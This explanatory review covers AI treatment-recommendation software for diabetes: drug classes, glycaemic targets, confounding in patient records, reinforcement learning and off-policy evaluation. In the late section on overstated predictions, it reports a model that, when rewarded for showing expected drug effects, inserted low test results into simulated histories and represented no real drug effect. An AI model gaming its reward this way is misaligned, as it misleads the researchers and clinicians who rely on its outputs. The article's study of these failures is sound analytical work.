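# AI Treatment Recommendations for Diabetes Built on Patient Records: Evidence and Safety

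## How diabetes drugs and doses are chosen, and what the software recommends

Diabetes is a group of chronic diseases in which glucose builds up in the blood because the pancreas makes too little insulin, the body responds poorly to it, or both. Insulin is the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's cells. Treatment involves choosing drugs and doses, and revising them whenever the disease or the patient's life changes. Software trained on earlier patients' records can now suggest which drug to add or how many units of insulin to inject. To judge these suggestions, readers need some knowledge of what doctors consider when they decide without the software.

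### The two main types, and how clinicians measure control

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas makes almost no insulin, so patients must take it for life, by injection or pump. In type 2, by far the more common form, the body resists insulin and the pancreas gradually fails to make enough to compensate. There are many more treatment options for type 2, and doctors usually start insulin when two or three other drugs together have failed to control glucose, according to the review *Diabetes Mellitus and Stroke*.

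The standard measure of diabetes control is HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached. Haemoglobin is the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, which live for about three months, so HbA1c reflects average glucose over roughly that time. Laboratories report it in mmol/mol or as a percentage, and a difference of 1 mmol/mol is about 0.09 percentage points. *Type 2 diabetes in adults* (2015, last updated February 2026), the guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), sets a target of 48 mmol/mol (6.5%) for people whose treatment does not tend to cause low glucose and 53 mmol/mol (7.0%) for people on a drug that does. Clinicians step up treatment at 58 mmol/mol (7.5%). The American equivalent is the Standards of Care, which the American Diabetes Association (ADA) issued for 2026 as a supplement to *Diabetes Care*. Bennett (2026), in *Pharmacologic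 Approaches to Glycemic Treatment*, a newsletter for pharmacists from Montana's health department, summarises its goals: below 7% for most adults, below 6.5% for healthy people at little risk of low glucose, and below 8% for older people with other illnesses.

HbA1c reflects average blood glucose, so two people can have the same result even if one has steady glucose and the other swings between high and low. Disorders of the red cells make the test unreliable, and NICE warns that an unexpectedly low result can come from failing kidneys or sudden weight loss. Software that counts every fall in HbA1c as a success will occasionally count one caused by illness.

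Glucose sensors sit under the skin and take a reading every few minutes, so they show variation that an average leaves out. Time in range is the share of time the sensor reads between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). For most adults, the ADA goals are more than 70% time in range, or nearly 17 hours a day, with less than 4% below 70 mg/dL and less than 1%, or about a quarter of an hour, below 54 mg/dL. For older people with complex health problems, the goals are more cautious, with more than 50% in range and less than 1% below 70 mg/dL. NICE restricts sensors to people on insulin, which helps to explain why studies of insulin dosing tend to report time in range and studies of drug choice tend to report HbA1c.

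Hypoglycaemia is blood glucose below 70 mg/dL, and it is clinically significant below 54 mg/dL. An episode is severe when the person needs someone else's help to recover, because the brain runs short of fuel, which can cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. Ketoacidosis results from too little insulin. Cells cannot use glucose, so the body burns fat instead, releasing acids called ketones that build up in the blood to life-threatening levels. It is mainly a danger of type 1 diabetes, but one class of drugs for type 2 can also cause it, sometimes when glucose is close to normal, so a tool that monitors only glucose could miss it.

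### The five drug classes

Metformin, a cheap tablet that mainly reduces the liver's output of glucose, has long been the first drug for type 2 diabetes. *A systematic review and meta‐analysis of the relative benefit* of two drugs over one reports a failure rate of 40% to 60% for metformin alone, and among patients who start with an HbA1c of 8.0% or more, fewer than 30% reach their target. When metformin is not enough, the next drug usually comes from one of five classes.

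| Drug class | How it works | Main benefit | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPP-4 inhibitors (such as sitagliptin) | Block the enzyme that breaks down GLP-1, a gut hormone that prompts insulin release after meals | Moderate glucose lowering with few side effects | Few direct harms, but no heart or kidney protection |
| GLP-1 receptor agonists (such as semaglutide) | Imitate GLP-1, and also slow the stomach and reduce appetite | Strong glucose lowering, weight loss, fewer heart attacks and strokes | Nausea and vomiting; rarely, inflammation of the pancreas |
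| SGLT2 inhibitors (such as dapagliflozin) | Make the kidneys pass glucose into the urine | Fewer heart failure admissions, slower kidney decline | Genital infections, dehydration; rarely, ketoacidosis |
| Sulfonylureas (such as gliclazide) | Make the pancreas release more insulin, even when glucose is not high | Strong glucose lowering at low cost | Hypoglycaemia, weight gain |
| Thiazolidinediones (such as pioglitazone) | Make the body's tissues respond better to insulin | Strong glucose lowering with little hypoglycaemia | Weight gain, fractures, worse heart failure |

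The five classes do not include insulin or tirzepatide, a newer injection that acts on the receptors for GLP-1 and a second gut hormone.

The best data on benefit and harm are for SGLT2 inhibitors. In the evidence behind NICE's *Initial medicines* (2026), a chapter of the same guideline, 123 of every 1,000 people not taking the drug had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death over three years, compared with 107 to 115 of those taking it. Hospital admissions for heart failure fell from 54 per 1,000 to between 26 and 40. Of every 1,000 people who take the drug, 10 to 100 get a genital infection, and 1 or fewer has ketoacidosis or another rare, severe event. The committee judged that the benefits outweigh the harms for most people.

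The choice between GLP-1 receptor agonists and SGLT2 inhibitors depends on whether the patient is at greater risk of heart failure or stroke. *Therapeutic potential of GLP-1 receptor agonists and SGLT2 inhibitors in diabetic neuropathy* compares each class with standard treatment by odds ratio, where 1 means no difference and lower is better. The two classes reduce deaths by almost the same amount (0.87 and 0.88). SGLT2 inhibitors reduce heart failure admissions more, with a ratio of 0.66 compared with 0.91 for GLP-1 receptor agonists. GLP-1 receptor agonists also reduce non-fatal strokes (0.87), while SGLT2 inhibitors have almost no effect on them (0.99).

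### What guidelines use to choose

Heart and kidney disease are the first considerations in choosing a drug. The ADA advises clinicians to give people with heart disease, heart failure or chronic kidney disease a drug with proven benefit for those organs, whatever their HbA1c. NICE now goes further and recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor alongside metformin from the start for nearly everyone, except some frail patients and people with advanced kidney disease. It recommends adding weekly semaglutide for people who already have arterial disease. NICE also advises clinicians to consider continuing an SGLT2 inhibitor for its heart and kidney benefits even if it has not brought HbA1c to target, so HbA1c, which most software predicts, does not decide whether the patient stays on the drug.

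The next factor in choosing a drug is weight. Novo Nordisk's *ADA* (2026), a slide set that adapts the ADA's charts, ranks semaglutide and tirzepatide highest for weight loss and lists metformin and DPP-4 inhibitors as neutral. Novo Nordisk makes semaglutide, but the ranking is the ADA's. The same charts put sulfonylureas, pioglitazone and SGLT2 inhibitors in the same band for glucose lowering. A tool that ranked drugs by glucose lowering alone could therefore rate these three classes about equally, even though they differ greatly in their effects on the heart, weight and the risk of hypoglycaemia.

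NICE suggests looser targets for people whom hypoglycaemia could seriously harm, such as those who are prone to falls, no longer feel the warning signs, or drive for a living. It also notes that sulfonylureas and insulin raise the risk of falls in frail patients. Some cautions depend on information that blood tests cannot provide. Before prescribing an SGLT2 inhibitor, clinicians should check for earlier ketoacidosis, current illness, dehydration and a very low carbohydrate diet. The NICE committee had seen multiple avoidable cases of ketoacidosis that led to hospital admission. A model that receives only age, weight and laboratory results cannot account for a ketogenic diet, which a doctor finds out about by asking.

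The guidelines differ in how they weigh cost. For a patient with no heart disease, kidney disease or obesity whose glucose is still too high on metformin and an SGLT2 inhibitor, NICE offers a DPP-4 inhibitor next, and then a sulfonylurea, pioglitazone or insulin. SFHP's *Diabetes Education Provider Flyer*, a Californian health plan's summary of American guidance, describes DPP-4 inhibitors, sulfonylureas and thiazolidinediones as fallbacks when price or side effects rule out the preferred drugs. The difference is sharper for kidney disease. NICE's committee accepted that semaglutide had shown clinically important kidney benefits in a large trial, but declined to recommend it for kidney disease because it was not cost-effective at British prices. The ADA's chart lists GLP-1 receptor agonists with proven kidney benefit as an option for the same patients. American guidance also differs somewhat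 on this point. *Cardiometabolic drugs after stroke* includes a table of recommendations from a joint 2026 guideline by the ADA and three other societies, which says GLP-1 receptor agonists are not a primary kidney-protective therapy.

When software is graded by its agreement with "the guideline", the same recommendation can be correct in the United States and wrong in the United Kingdom, even if no one disputes the medical facts.

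### Why insulin is different

Tablets for type 2 diabetes come in a few fixed strengths, and most patients settle on one, but insulin has no standard dose. The amount a person needs changes with meals, exercise, weight, infection, kidney function and other drugs, especially steroids, and two people of the same size can need very different amounts. Clinicians therefore titrate insulin, adjusting the dose in steps and watching the response. Someone who starts a long-acting insulin at bedtime might add two units every three days until the morning glucose reading reaches its target, and cut back after any low reading. If long-acting insulin is not enough, a short-acting insulin before meals adds several more doses a day, each adjusted separately. Illness disrupts all of these doses, so NICE wants each patient's plan to include sick-day rules, covering insulin doses if the patient uses it.

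Mistakes in insulin dosing can cause harm quickly. A mealtime insulin starts to work in about 15 minutes and peaks within an hour or two, so a patient who takes double the right dose at dinner may be unconscious by midnight. In type 1 diabetes, too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis within a day.

A poor choice of drug class usually takes far longer to cause harm. NICE recommends measuring HbA1c every three to six months while treatment is changing, so a drug that does little for glucose can go unnoticed for that long, and the damage from high glucose to eyes, nerves and kidneys builds over years. Going by NICE's figures, a tool that steered 1,000 suitable patients away from SGLT2 inhibitors for three years would lead to roughly 8 to 16 extra heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths and 14 to 28 extra admissions for heart failure, and no single doctor would be likely to notice.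 However, a sulfonylurea can cause severe hypoglycaemia within days in a frail person with weak kidneys, and an SGLT2 inhibitor can cause ketoacidosis in someone who is vomiting and cannot drink.

### What the software does

Most of the software is clinical decision support, which gives clinicians patient-specific information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. In *Algor‐Ethics in Diabetes Care*, Bemporad, De Domenico and Pozzilli (2026) treat insulin titration and drug choice as separate domains, and argue that each domain of AI in diabetes needs its own ethical evaluation because the acceptable uncertainty and the clinical risk differ.

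Tools that rank drug classes predict a patient's result on each class from routine facts such as age, weight, HbA1c and kidney function. Bemporad and colleagues cite a model that does this for the five classes in the table above. The doctor sees the ranking during an appointment, perhaps once or twice a year, and nobody learns whether the prediction was right until the next blood test. Even then, the patient has taken only one of the drugs, so the results on the other four remain unknown.

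Insulin dosing tools work on a much shorter timescale. They use recent glucose readings, current doses and other illnesses to recommend a number of insulin units, which a doctor or nurse accepts, changes or rejects. However, at least one outpatient system, d-Nav, automates dose changes so that patients need a physician less often. Researchers have compared several insulin dosing tools with specialists in randomised trials.

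Language models, the technology behind chatbots, write advice in ordinary prose. A general-purpose model has learned from a wide range of text, which may include guidelines and textbooks, rather than from records of how patients fared on particular drugs. It can answer nearly any question about treatment, which makes its advice hard to check. A tool that ranks five drug classes can only put them in the wrong order, but written advice can name the right drug at the wrong dose or omit a warning that is important for that patient.

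Automated insulin delivery systems, unlike recommendation software, change doses without a clinician's decision. An algorithm receives glucose readings from a sensor and adjusts the flow from an insulin pump every few minutes. Bennett notes that the ADA advises clinicians to offer these systems to everyone with type 1 diabetes. Their safety record is weak evidence about the safety of recommendation software, because the system can partly offset an excessive dose minutes later by cutting the pump's flow, while a dose that a nurse has injected on the software's advice stays in the body until it wears off.

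### What "safe" means

A recommendation tool counts as safe here if it causes no excess serious harm, patients do better with it than with ordinary care, it is reliable across different groups of patients, and its errors are caught before they reach the patient.

Serious harm means severe hypoglycaemia, ketoacidosis, avoidable hospital admission and death. These events are rare, so a small trial in which none occur gives only limited reassurance. If 100 patients use a tool and none has ketoacidosis, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. This figure comes from a statistical rule that, when no events occur, the upper 95% limit is three divided by the number of patients. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 in this way takes about 3,000 patients, and showing that the rate is no higher than in a comparison group takes more.

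A tool's benefit should be judged against ordinary care, but the quality of that care varies, and improving on poor care is a modest achievement. NICE cites evidence that British doctors under-prescribe SGLT2 inhibitors, particularly to women, older people, some ethnic groups and people in deprived areas, so even a crude tool might improve on current prescribing. Other measures might improve care just as much. *Pragmatic Person-Centered Care for Diabetes in Myanmar* describes a five-year stewardship programme during which nurses' accuracy in giving insulin rose by 14% and hypoglycaemia fell from 8.27% to 5.03%.

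Good average results can hide bad ones in a minority of patients. Sulfonylureas cause more hypoglycaemia as kidney function declines, so a tool that generally favours them could be dangerous for patients with reduced kidney function. Bemporad and colleagues list ethnic minorities, older adults, poorer people and patients with unusual forms of diabetes as under-represented in many datasets. Trials do not always fill the gap. NICE found no outcome evidence for people with frailty, and no trial devoted to people whose type 2 diabetes began before age 40.

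Clinicians usually have to catch errors, and Bemporad and colleagues place final responsibility with them. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation even when available information shows it is wrong. Other safeguards include a maximum dose built into the software, a pharmacist's check, or a patient who notices an odd number. How much these safeguards can do depends on the time available. A pharmacist may have days to query an unsuitable tablet, but a nurse at the bedside has perhaps a minute to question an insulin dose.

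## Why patient records do not directly show which treatment is best

A patient's record shows what happened on the drug the patient took, not what would have happened on another. Suppose a woman starts gliclazide in March and her HbA1c is 58 mmol/mol a year later. On dapagliflozin it might have been 54 or 63, but nobody can find out. Software that recommends drugs has to estimate that number from other patients who took dapagliflozin. Those patients took it for a reason, and that reason often affects how they fared.

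### The quantity the software has to estimate

Statisticians write Y(a) for the outcome a patient would have on drug a, and Y(b) for the same patient's outcome on drug b. The individual treatment effect is the difference between the two. Since one of them never happens, researchers settle for an average over patients who look alike on paper:

E[Y(a) − Y(b) | X = x]

Here E means the average, X stands for the recorded features, and x is one set of values, such as a man of 62 with a body mass index (BMI) of 34 and an HbA1c of 75. If the outcome is HbA1c after a year and the formula gives −3, men like him finish 3 mmol/mol lower on drug a than on drug b, on average. Some of them would still do better on drug b. Adding more features makes the group more like him but leaves fewer patients to average over.

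Zhao (2026) lists the assumptions that such estimates need in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review of the field. The records must contain every confounder (exchangeability), similar patients must have received each drug (positivity), and each treatment name must always refer to the same treatment (consistency). All three assumptions can fail in diabetes.

A confounder is anything that influences both the choice of drug and the outcome. *The Medical Deconfounder* (2019) gives BMI as an example. Doctors often prescribe weight-lowering drugs alongside diabetes drugs to heavier patients, who also tend to have higher HbA1c. If the records omit BMI, the weight-lowering drug can appear to raise HbA1c. Wealth can also be a confounder, and is harder to find in a medical record. *Data-Driven Allocation of Preventive Care With Application to Diabetes Mellitus Type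 II* (2023), which estimates the effect of metformin on the risk of developing diabetes, notes that wealthier patients enrol in preventive care more often and can also afford a healthier life. The paper calculates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain away the estimated effect. It argues that nothing unrecorded is likely to predict diabetes as well as age does, and concludes that the effect is robust. This argument is fair for a single missing factor, but several weaker ones could act together.

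Similar patients have not always received each drug, a problem known as lack of overlap. For example, guidelines rule out metformin for people with very poor kidney function. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) used Singapore records in which doctors did not add metformin at 99.6% of visits by such patients. A model that estimates metformin's effect in this group has almost nobody to learn from, so it has to extrapolate from people with healthier kidneys, who face much less of the danger the rule exists to prevent. New drugs pose the same problem. *A five-drug class model using routinely available clinical features to optimise prescribing* (Dennis, Young and colleagues, 2025) left out semaglutide because its English records held only 679 usable cases of patients starting the drug.

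Treatments are also loosely defined in patient records. "Started a sulfonylurea" can mean a low dose, a high dose, or tablets the patient never took. Dennis and colleagues had no data on whether patients took their medicine. Zhao adds that a hospital record may show that a doctor ordered a drug without showing that the patient received it. Talukdar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of using EHR as real-world evidence*, attribute these problems to hospitals having designed electronic records for administration and billing, and to differences in how institutions define and enter data.

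Researchers can check overlap by counting patients. However, as Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, no statistical test can verify that the data include every confounder, so people who know the disease have to judge whether any are missing.

### Confounding by indication, with numbers

Records most often mislead because of confounding by indication, which means that the reason for prescribing a drug also affects the outcome. Suppose patients with mild diabetes start with an HbA1c of 65 mmol/mol and patients with severe diabetes start with 90. Drug A lowers everyone's HbA1c by 10 and drug B lowers it by 12, so B is better by 2. But doctors tend to save B for severe cases.

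| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild patients, starting at 65 | 80 patients, finishing at 55 | 20 patients, finishing at 53 |
| Severe patients, starting at 90 | 20 patients, finishing at 80 | 80 patients, finishing at 78 |
| Average final HbA1c | 60 | 73 |

B is actually better than A by 2, but comparing the averages makes A look better by 13 because the patients had different starting values. Patients on A started at 70 on average and patients on B at 85, and B's advantage only reduces that gap from 15 to 13.

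Stratifying by severity, which means comparing mild patients with mild and severe with severe, shows the true difference between the drugs. Patients on B finish 2 lower in both rows. To get a single overall figure, the analyst can estimate the average if all 200 patients took the same drug. Half are mild and half severe, so the average would be 67.5 on A and 65.5 on B.

The analyst cannot make this correction if the records leave out severity, because only the bottom row is then available. Even with a million patients, the false gap would still be 13, and the confidence interval around it would be very narrow.

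Diabetes records usually include the starting HbA1c, so an analyst could compare the falls in this example, 10 and 12. But real patients also differ in other ways. In the records used by Dennis and colleagues, average HbA1c fell from 77.9 to 66.8 mmol/mol in people who started a GLP-1 receptor agonist, and from 72.2 to 65.1 in people who started a DPP-4 inhibitor. The fall was about 4 mmol/mol larger on the GLP-1 receptor agonists, even though final HbA1c was slightly lower on the DPP-4 inhibitors. The GLP-1 group was also much heavier, with an average BMI of 37.8 compared with 32.0, and 23% of them had already tried four or more other drug classes, compared with 2% of the DPP-4 group. A fair comparison has to account for these differences and for anything else that led doctors to choose an injection.

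Complex models trained on patient records can also get a drug's effect wrong. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *FlatASCEND*, trained a model on hospital records to continue a patient's history. For each comparison, they took 500 patients and generated two sets of continuations, one with a given drug and one without it. Steroids raised simulated glucose, as they do in real patients. Insulin raised it by nearly as much, even though it lowers glucose in real patients, because doctors give insulin to people whose glucose is high. In a smaller test, the researchers scrambled the order of each patient's history. The steroid effect halved, while the insulin effect barely changed, which suggests that the model had learned a general association between insulin and high glucose and was not responding to the individual patient. Overall, 4 of the 10 comparisons gave wrong results, 3 of them statistically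 significant.

Patient records often omit the indication, or reason for treatment. *Bayesian analysis of longitudinal studies with treatment by indication* (2019) notes that the natural remedy for treatment by indication is to compare people who had similar reasons for treatment at similar times after diagnosis, but that records typically lack those details for untreated people. For example, doctors seldom record why a patient did not need insulin.

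### Predicting the outcome and predicting the difference

Statisticians call a patient's features prognostic, predictive or both. Prognostic features predict the outcome on any drug. Starting HbA1c is an example, since people who start high tend to finish high whatever they take. Features are predictive if they help predict the difference in outcome between drugs. Kidney function is an example, because SGLT2 inhibitors lower glucose less when kidney function is poor, while other classes depend on the kidneys less.

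Only the predictive features help in choosing a treatment, and a model can forecast outcomes very well without using them. Suppose that starting HbA1c varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15 mmol/mol and that two drugs, assigned at random, each lower it by 10 mmol/mol on average. Men do 3 mmol/mol better on drug A, and women do 3 mmol/mol better on drug B. A model that uses only starting HbA1c will explain 99% of the variation in final HbA1c but will not help choose between the drugs. One that uses only sex and drug will pick the better drug for every patient, even though it explains only 1% of the variation.

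A model's overall accuracy is therefore poor evidence of whether its treatment recommendations are good or bad. Dennis and colleagues' model explains only 28% of the variation in final HbA1c, but they caution that such figures give no direct insight into how well it predicts differences between drugs. Judging that requires comparing predicted differences with observed ones.

Prognostic features, which shift the forecast equally for all five drug classes, help to correct for confounding. Dennis and colleagues included ethnicity, deprivation and smoking only as prognostic features. They let nine other features, including age, sex, BMI and kidney function, change the predicted difference between drugs. If one class works better in some ethnic group for reasons that those nine features do not capture, the model will miss it.

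It is also harder to estimate how the gap in effect between two drugs varies across patients than to estimate the average gap. Measuring how much the gap differs between men and women takes about four times as many patients as measuring the average gap with the same precision, even if the sexes are equally represented. This need for more patients is a large part of the appeal of records, which cover far more people than trials do.

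### Three ways to get from records to a recommendation

The simplest method is a regression with interactions between drugs and patient features. An ordinary regression adds up separate contributions from age, BMI, drug and so on, so the predicted difference between two drugs is the same for everybody and the same drug always ranks first. An interaction term lets that difference depend on the patient. In an invented example, final HbA1c on drug B minus final HbA1c on drug A equals 6 − 0.2 × BMI. The model would then favour A at a BMI of 25, where HbA1c ends 1 mmol/mol higher on B, and favour B at a BMI of 40, where it ends 2 mmol/mol lower on B. The five-drug model works like this but uses curves instead of straight lines. A clinician can inspect such a formula to see which features most affect the recommendation, but it treats each prescription as a single decision with a single outcome.

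Predict-then-optimise has two stages. A model first predicts the results of each option, such as HbA1c, weight and the chance of hypoglycaemia. A second program then searches for the option with the best overall score, within limits like a budget or a list of forbidden drugs. This suits decisions with several goals, but somebody has to decide how large a fall in HbA1c justifies one more episode of hypoglycaemia.

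As Zhao notes, a model that predicts outcomes more accurately does not necessarily choose treatments better. If a patient would finish at 58 on drug A and 60 on drug B, a model that predicts 68 and 70 is wrong by 10 both times but still picks the right drug. Another model that predicts 60 and 59 is far more accurate but picks the wrong one.

Reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions. The state is what the software has recorded about the patient when a decision is made, the action is the option chosen, and the reward is a number that scores what happens next. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest total reward over time. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to insulin doses.

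Nambiar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose drugs, with data from 1.3 million visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes. They described each patient's state with 55 variables, including laboratory results, other illnesses and the previous prescription. The 13 possible actions were to keep, raise or lower the current doses, or to add a drug from one of ten groups. The reward was +1 if the next HbA1c was 7% or lower, −2 for hypoglycaemia and −4 for a complication or death. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, two visits with HbA1c on target therefore cancel out one episode of hypoglycaemia, and four cancel out a death. Zhao argues that developers should not express absolute prohibitions in high-stakes care only as large penalties, because an optimiser can offset the penalties with rewards elsewhere. Nambiar and colleagues also tried the stricter approach of removing the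 forbidden drugs for each patient and choosing the best remaining option.

Many of these algorithms learn a quantity called Q, the total future reward expected from taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next state, on average)

The immediate reward is r, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for a little less. The algorithm starts with rough estimates of Q and revises them until the two sides of the equation agree. This lets it attribute a low glucose reading in the morning to a dose of insulin given the evening before.

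Insulin suits reinforcement learning better than most treatments, because each dose has a measurable result within hours. Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, prepared a public dataset of 376,310 decisions about insulin infusions for 12,209 intensive care patients. The state is a sequence of up to 400 recent events, such as test results and drug doses. The actions are to leave the infusion unchanged, stop it, or change it by up to about 5 units an hour, and the reward depends on the next glucose reading. Frost and Harris acknowledge that the nurses and doctors who made these decisions could see the patient, and that these visual cues are confounders that no dataset includes.

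A reinforcement learning program can learn a game by trying bad moves and losing, but it has to learn how to treat patients from past records alone. It tends to make mistakes where those records contain few relevant cases. Gottesman and colleagues trained one on records of intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it recommended minimal treatment for the sickest. Nearly all of the sickest patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm had many examples of aggressive treatment ending badly and few, if any, examples of minimal treatment.

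In the Singapore diabetes records, a standard algorithm matched the doctors' decisions at only 1.5% of visits. It recommended stepping up treatment at 97.5% of visits where HbA1c was above 7%, while the doctors did so at 40%, and it broke safety rules more often than they did. A more cautious algorithm, which gives lower scores to actions that are rare in the data, matched the doctors' decisions at 62.5% of visits and followed each of the four safety rules at least 98.7% of the time. However, software that stays close to past practice will also repeat its faults. The doctors' most common action was to change nothing, and they did so at about half of the visits where HbA1c was above target, which may partly reflect rushed appointments.

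### Judging a policy that nobody has followed

Before anyone tries a new policy on patients, researchers want to know how it would have performed. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from records made while doctors were following their own judgement. The best-known method is importance sampling, which gives extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. If doctors chose a drug for 10% of similar patients and the new policy would choose it for all of them, each patient who received it counts ten times. For a series of decisions, the method multiplies the weights together:

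weight = product over all decisions of (probability of the action under the new policy ÷ probability under the doctors)

If the new policy always recommends exactly one action, a patient whose doctors depart from it even once gets a weight of zero and is excluded from the estimate. If the policy and the doctors agree half the time, only about 1 patient in 1,000 will match on all ten of ten decisions.

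The standard warning sign is a low effective sample size. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) defines the effective sample size as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 99 patients each have a weight of 1 and one patient has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4, and that patient's outcome largely determines the result.

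Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a learned policy on the records of 3,855 sepsis patients. On average, only 25 patients had a non-zero weight and so counted in the evaluation, and those 25 had unusually short stays. Even for a policy of always taking the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients counted. Under one version of the method, a policy of never treating anybody scored highest, because the only patients who matched it were those who had needed no treatment, and they were less ill to begin with.

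The doctors' probabilities of choosing each action are also uncertain, because nobody recorded them and researchers have to estimate them. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that the result depends critically on how well calibrated that estimate is. If doctors chose an action 5% of the time but the model estimates 2%, each matching patient counts 50 times instead of 20.

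These problems cast doubt on the scores in the Singapore study. Importance sampling scored the doctors at −6.7, the standard algorithm at −3.1 and the cautious algorithm at 3.7. The standard algorithm outscored the doctors even though it agreed with them at 1.5% of visits and broke more safety rules than the cautious algorithm. Because the method rated such a policy above ordinary care, the cautious algorithm's higher score is weak evidence that it would improve on the doctors' treatment.

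Another approach is to test the new policy on a model of how patients respond. This requires an assumption about the effects of treatments that doctors rarely gave. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, examined a widely used simulation of sepsis care in which the records support only 2,238 of 17,825 combinations of state and action. By default, its designers assume that a rare treatment works like the average of the common ones. On that assumption, choosing treatments at random scores 0.78, the same as the clinicians, where 1 means that every patient survives. If rare treatments are assumed to be fatal, random choice scores 0.01 and the clinicians score 0.42. The records cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth. Alif and colleagues recommend reporting the full range of possible scores for each policy. When they did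 so, only 6.6% of the comparisons that involved rare treatments had a clear winner without further assumptions.

A large effective sample would not remove confounding, which can enter through the reward itself. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained policies for choosing anti-clotting drugs on the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients. Under a common evaluation method, the estimated gain over the doctors was small but highly significant (0.0101, p = 0.0002). A standard sensitivity test suggested that only a very strong unrecorded confounder could explain it. However, the reward was based on disability after three months, which depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. When Rhee rewarded only the part of the outcome that the patient's condition on admission did not predict, the gain shrank to 0.0025 and was no longer significant (p = 0.29). This correction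 may also remove some real benefit, but Rhee estimates the loss at about a quarter, too little to explain the drop. A diabetes tool that uses final HbA1c as its reward is open to the same error, since final HbA1c depends largely on the patient's starting level.

The safest approach is to evaluate only policies that resemble what doctors already do, which Gottesman and colleagues recommend. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds its policies from past practice. One decision tree predicts whether a patient will switch treatment, and another predicts which treatment they will switch to. The records therefore contain many patients whose treatment matched what the policy recommends. Such a policy is easier to evaluate, but it can improve on ordinary care only modestly.

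### Why the best of several predictions is too good

Even without confounding, recommending the drug with the highest predicted benefit tends to overstate that benefit. Suppose two drugs would each lower a patient's HbA1c by exactly 10 mmol/mol, and the model's prediction for each is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The higher prediction is 12 in three cases out of four and 8 in the other, so the recommended drug's predicted fall averages 11, while the actual fall is 10. With five such drugs, all the predictions are too low only once in 32 times, so the average predicted fall rises to nearly 11.9. The software then appears to lower HbA1c by almost 2 mmol/mol more than a random choice would, although it gives no real gain because the drugs are equally effective.

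Each prediction is right on average, but choosing the drug with the best prediction introduces bias, because that drug is more likely to be one whose prediction was too favourable. This bias grows with the number of drugs compared and the size of the prediction errors, so it is worst for unusual patients, for whom the model has the least data.

This matters whenever researchers estimate a tool's benefit from its own predictions. Dennis and colleagues estimate that average HbA1c would have been 4.3 mmol/mol lower if every patient had received the drug their model ranked best. They calculated this figure by subtracting the model's predictions for the top-ranked drugs from its predictions for the drugs patients actually took. The model learned from more than 100,000 treatment starts, so its random errors may be small, but this calculation cannot measure them.

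In reinforcement learning the overstatement can build up, because the formula for Q takes the highest of several estimates at every step. Nambiar and colleagues describe a common remedy, using one network to select the action and a second to estimate its value. This helps only partly. In the sepsis study by Gottesman and colleagues, the model's estimate for its own policy was about 70, although saving every patient would have scored only about 50. Rhee found that the algorithms' estimates for their own policies were between 5 and 131 times as high as those from a separate evaluation.

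Training a model on the same measure later used to evaluate it is even riskier. Sainsbury and colleagues tried to improve their model by rewarding it for producing the expected drug effects on blood tests. Before this training, its comparison of GLP-1 receptor agonists with sulfonylureas gave an odds ratio of 0.98, which was in the right direction. Afterwards the ratio was 2.03, which is clearly wrong. The model had learned to earn the reward by inserting low test results directly into the simulated histories, without representing any effect of a drug.

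Researchers can remove the part of the problem that comes from chance by choosing the drug using one half of the records and estimating its effect using the other half. The errors in the second half are then unrelated to the choice, so in the two-drug example the estimate returns to 10 on average. This split does not remove confounding, because the same doctors with the same habits produced both halves. In the example with drugs A and B, each half would show A ahead by 13. Removing that error requires either a record of severity or a trial that assigns the drugs at random.

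## A five-drug model tested on English patient records

The drug-choice tool that Dennis and colleagues developed at the University of Exeter predicts a patient's HbA1c a year after starting each of the five drug classes that usually follow metformin. As far as its developers know, no earlier model compared more than two classes. Clinicians can already use it through an online calculator. In the main test, past patients who happened to start the class that the model ranks first had an HbA1c about 5 mmol/mol lower than similar patients who started another class. Much of that gap could reflect weaker drugs in the comparison group, so it overstates the benefit of tailoring the choice to the patient.

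### How the model ranks the drugs

The data came from the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a database of anonymised general practice records that covered 19.3% of the UK population. The researchers selected people in England aged 18 to 79 who started one of the five classes for the first time between January 2004 and October 2020, with an HbA1c between 53 and 110 mmol/mol. They excluded people on insulin and people taking the drug as their first diabetes treatment. A patient who tried three classes could appear three times, so the researchers counted drug initiations and used 100,107 of them to build the model.

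The model is a regression with this structure:

predicted HbA1c on drug d = starting constant for d + nine effects specific to d + effects shared by all five drugs

The nine features with drug-specific effects are age, sex, years since diagnosis, starting HbA1c, BMI, kidney function, HDL cholesterol, total cholesterol and alanine aminotransferase (ALT), a liver enzyme. The model represents the effect of each feature except sex as a restricted cubic spline, a smooth curve made of pieces joined at five set points. A drug's benefit can therefore rise with BMI and then flatten, which a straight line cannot represent. A regression with so many curves can easily fit chance patterns. To limit this, the researchers used a ridge penalty, which shrinks every estimated effect towards zero unless the data strongly support it.

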